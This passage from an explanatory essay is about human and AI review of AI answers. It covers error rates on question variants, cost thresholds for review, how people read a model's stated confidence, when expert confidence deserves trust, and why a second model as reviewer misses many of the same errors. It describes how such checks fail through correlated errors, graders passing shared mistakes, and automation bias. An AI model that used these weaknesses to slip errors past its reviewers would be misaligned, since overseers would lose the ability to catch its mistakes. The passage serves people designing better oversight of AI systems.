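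The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. All five got at least one answer right in every family of related questions, so they were able to answer each kind but did not do so reliably.

Part of the drop occurs because errors accumulate across questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time, even if the variants were no harder than the originals. A hospital that tests each kind of case once, in one wording, will learn only the 97% figure.

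These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They also measured accuracy, not flags, but a developer could adapt their design to test flags. The developer could run four versions of each test case, some with a changed fact that reverses the right answer, and count the families in which the system gave a wrong answer without flagging it. The case of the young man with chest pain would then count as a failure, even though the model diagnosed his original history correctly.

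### When a review is worth its cost

Under Chow's rule, an answer is worth reviewing when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error.

Suppose a law firm uses a program to file incoming documents. Checking a document costs $5 and misfiling one costs $20, so the threshold is 25%. A hospital uses another to diagnose chest pain. A doctor's review costs $100 and a wrong diagnosis costs $100,000 on average, so the threshold is 0.1%. The table applies these invented costs and the rates from the first table to 1,000 cases, assuming that a review always corrects an error.

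| | Review nothing | Review flagged answers | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, familiar cases | $1,000 | $638 | $5,000 |
| Filing, novel cases | $8,000 | $5,900 | $5,000 |
| Diagnosis, familiar cases | $5 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Diagnosis, novel cases | $40 million | $24 million | $100,000 |

For filing, the flag saves money on familiar documents. On novel ones, an unflagged answer has a 31% chance of being wrong, which is above the threshold, so the firm should check them all until it knows the new documents better. For diagnosis, even an unflagged answer on a familiar case has an error rate 11 times the threshold. The hospital therefore cannot skip a review because an answer is unflagged, but it can use flags to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

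Reviewers make mistakes too. If a clerk corrects only half of the errors, the filing threshold doubles to 50%, and even the flagged familiar documents are no longer worth reviewing.

An organization can flag more answers by lowering the level of doubt that triggers a flag, but with current confidence signals this would also flag many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that these signals' AUROCs cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It gives the example of a model that must discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Such a model would answer fewer than 40 questions in 100.

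### How people respond to expressed confidence

A flag also has to change what its reader does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States, most of them without expert knowledge of the subjects. They read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They were not shown the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

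| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

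In a second experiment, some participants read an answer with the words "I am not sure", while others read the same answer with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence closely followed this wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for reviewers of legal and medical work, where a long and detailed argument tends to look careful.

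Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that reports its uncertainty accurately. People's estimates of how likely the model was to be right became better calibrated, and people got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions did not improve.

This is probably because the participants had no better answer to give. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A reviewer can use a flag to decide where to look, but still needs the knowledge or the documents to find the right answer. A pharmacist who can look up a dose is much better placed than these participants, who had to rely mainly on the model's explanation.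 The models were also old, and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence about readers than about current systems.

### When an expert's confidence deserves trust

Psychologists have studied the same problem in human experts. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

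Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. People who forecast political events decades ahead don't meet the first, because no reliable cues exist.

Kahneman and Klein do not accept an expert's confidence as a substitute for these conditions. They explain that confidence often depends on how well the information behind a judgment fits together, and that flimsy evidence can fit together perfectly. Yax and colleagues found something similar in small language models. On distant questions, the models' predictions of their own accuracy followed how consistent their answers were.

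Experts can be good at noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern, which Klein regards as a mark of real expertise, but they are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions are faulty. This suggests giving more weight to an AI system's flag when it points to something in the case, such as a date later than the last amendment the system has, than to a general report of low or high confidence.

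The two conditions also help sort uses of AI. Suppose a program flags suspicious scans and a biopsy settles each one within days. The developer can quickly learn which flags were right, and checking a sample of unflagged patients would show what the program misses. A program that advises on unsettled law gets feedback years later, if a court ever rules. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed court judges among the professions with poor expert performance. The review listed physicians under both good and poor performance because they were skilled at some tasks and not at others.

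Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to confirm his hunches. A flag could produce similarly misleading feedback if reviewers approve unflagged answers without checking them. The records will then list those answers as correct, and a developer who trains the next flag on these records will train it to leave similar answers unflagged.

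There is evidence that reviewers relax in this way. Kahneman and Klein refer to studies of "automation bias", in which people became more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm was in charge. They still recommend that people supervise algorithms, partly to watch for changes in the environment that would make an algorithm obsolete.

The comparison with human experts has limits, because a model can learn from more marked questions than any person could answer in a lifetime. It may therefore meet the second condition easily for settled questions. But nobody has feedback on the first cases of a new kind, so neither a model nor an expert can meet that condition for them.

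### Adding a second model as reviewer

If one model misses 60% of its errors on novel cases, an obvious remedy is to have another model check its work. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors. Let *m* be the share of errors that each of them misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

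*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.6, both models miss 36% of errors if they are independent and 60% if they miss exactly the same ones. The table uses the same 1,000 novel cases as before, with 400 errors. Each model flags 40% of the errors and 10% of the right answers, and an answer counts as flagged if either model flags it. The correlation applies to false alarms as well as missed errors.

| Reviewers | Errors nobody flags | Right answers flagged | Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong |
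|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 240 | 60 | 31% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 144 | 114 | 23% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 192 | 87 | 27% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 240 | 60 | 31% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second model catches 48 more errors, compared with 96 if it were independent. Even if the models were independent, it would take seven of this quality to bring the error rate among unflagged answers below 5%, and together they would flag more than half of the right answers.

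Real models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of results, from 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

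These agreement rates matter when a reviewer works out its own answer and objects only if that answer differs from the first model's. If the reviewer also gets half of the first model's errors wrong, and both choose among the wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss. The reviewer would then overlook 17% of the first model's errors. With 60% agreement, it would overlook 30%.

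Models from the same company shared more errors, so choosing a reviewer from another company helps somewhat. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

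Using a different kind of program may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized "decision models" on grading work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels, since raters can follow unwritten conventions, but the data could not distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the models were trained similarly.

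Still, Song's planted errors show that a second model can help. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

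The instructions also matter, since OSVerify caught more errors by asking a single model narrower questions. But two models that learned the same outdated rule may both approve the same wrong answer, whatever their instructions. A check that uses different information can add more than a second model even if it is much weaker on its own. In the table's example, an independent check needs to catch only 20% of the errors to do as well as the second model at a correlation of 0.5. A simple program that looks up which version of a statute was in force on the date of a tenant's email could catch that many if enough of the errors come from changed rules.
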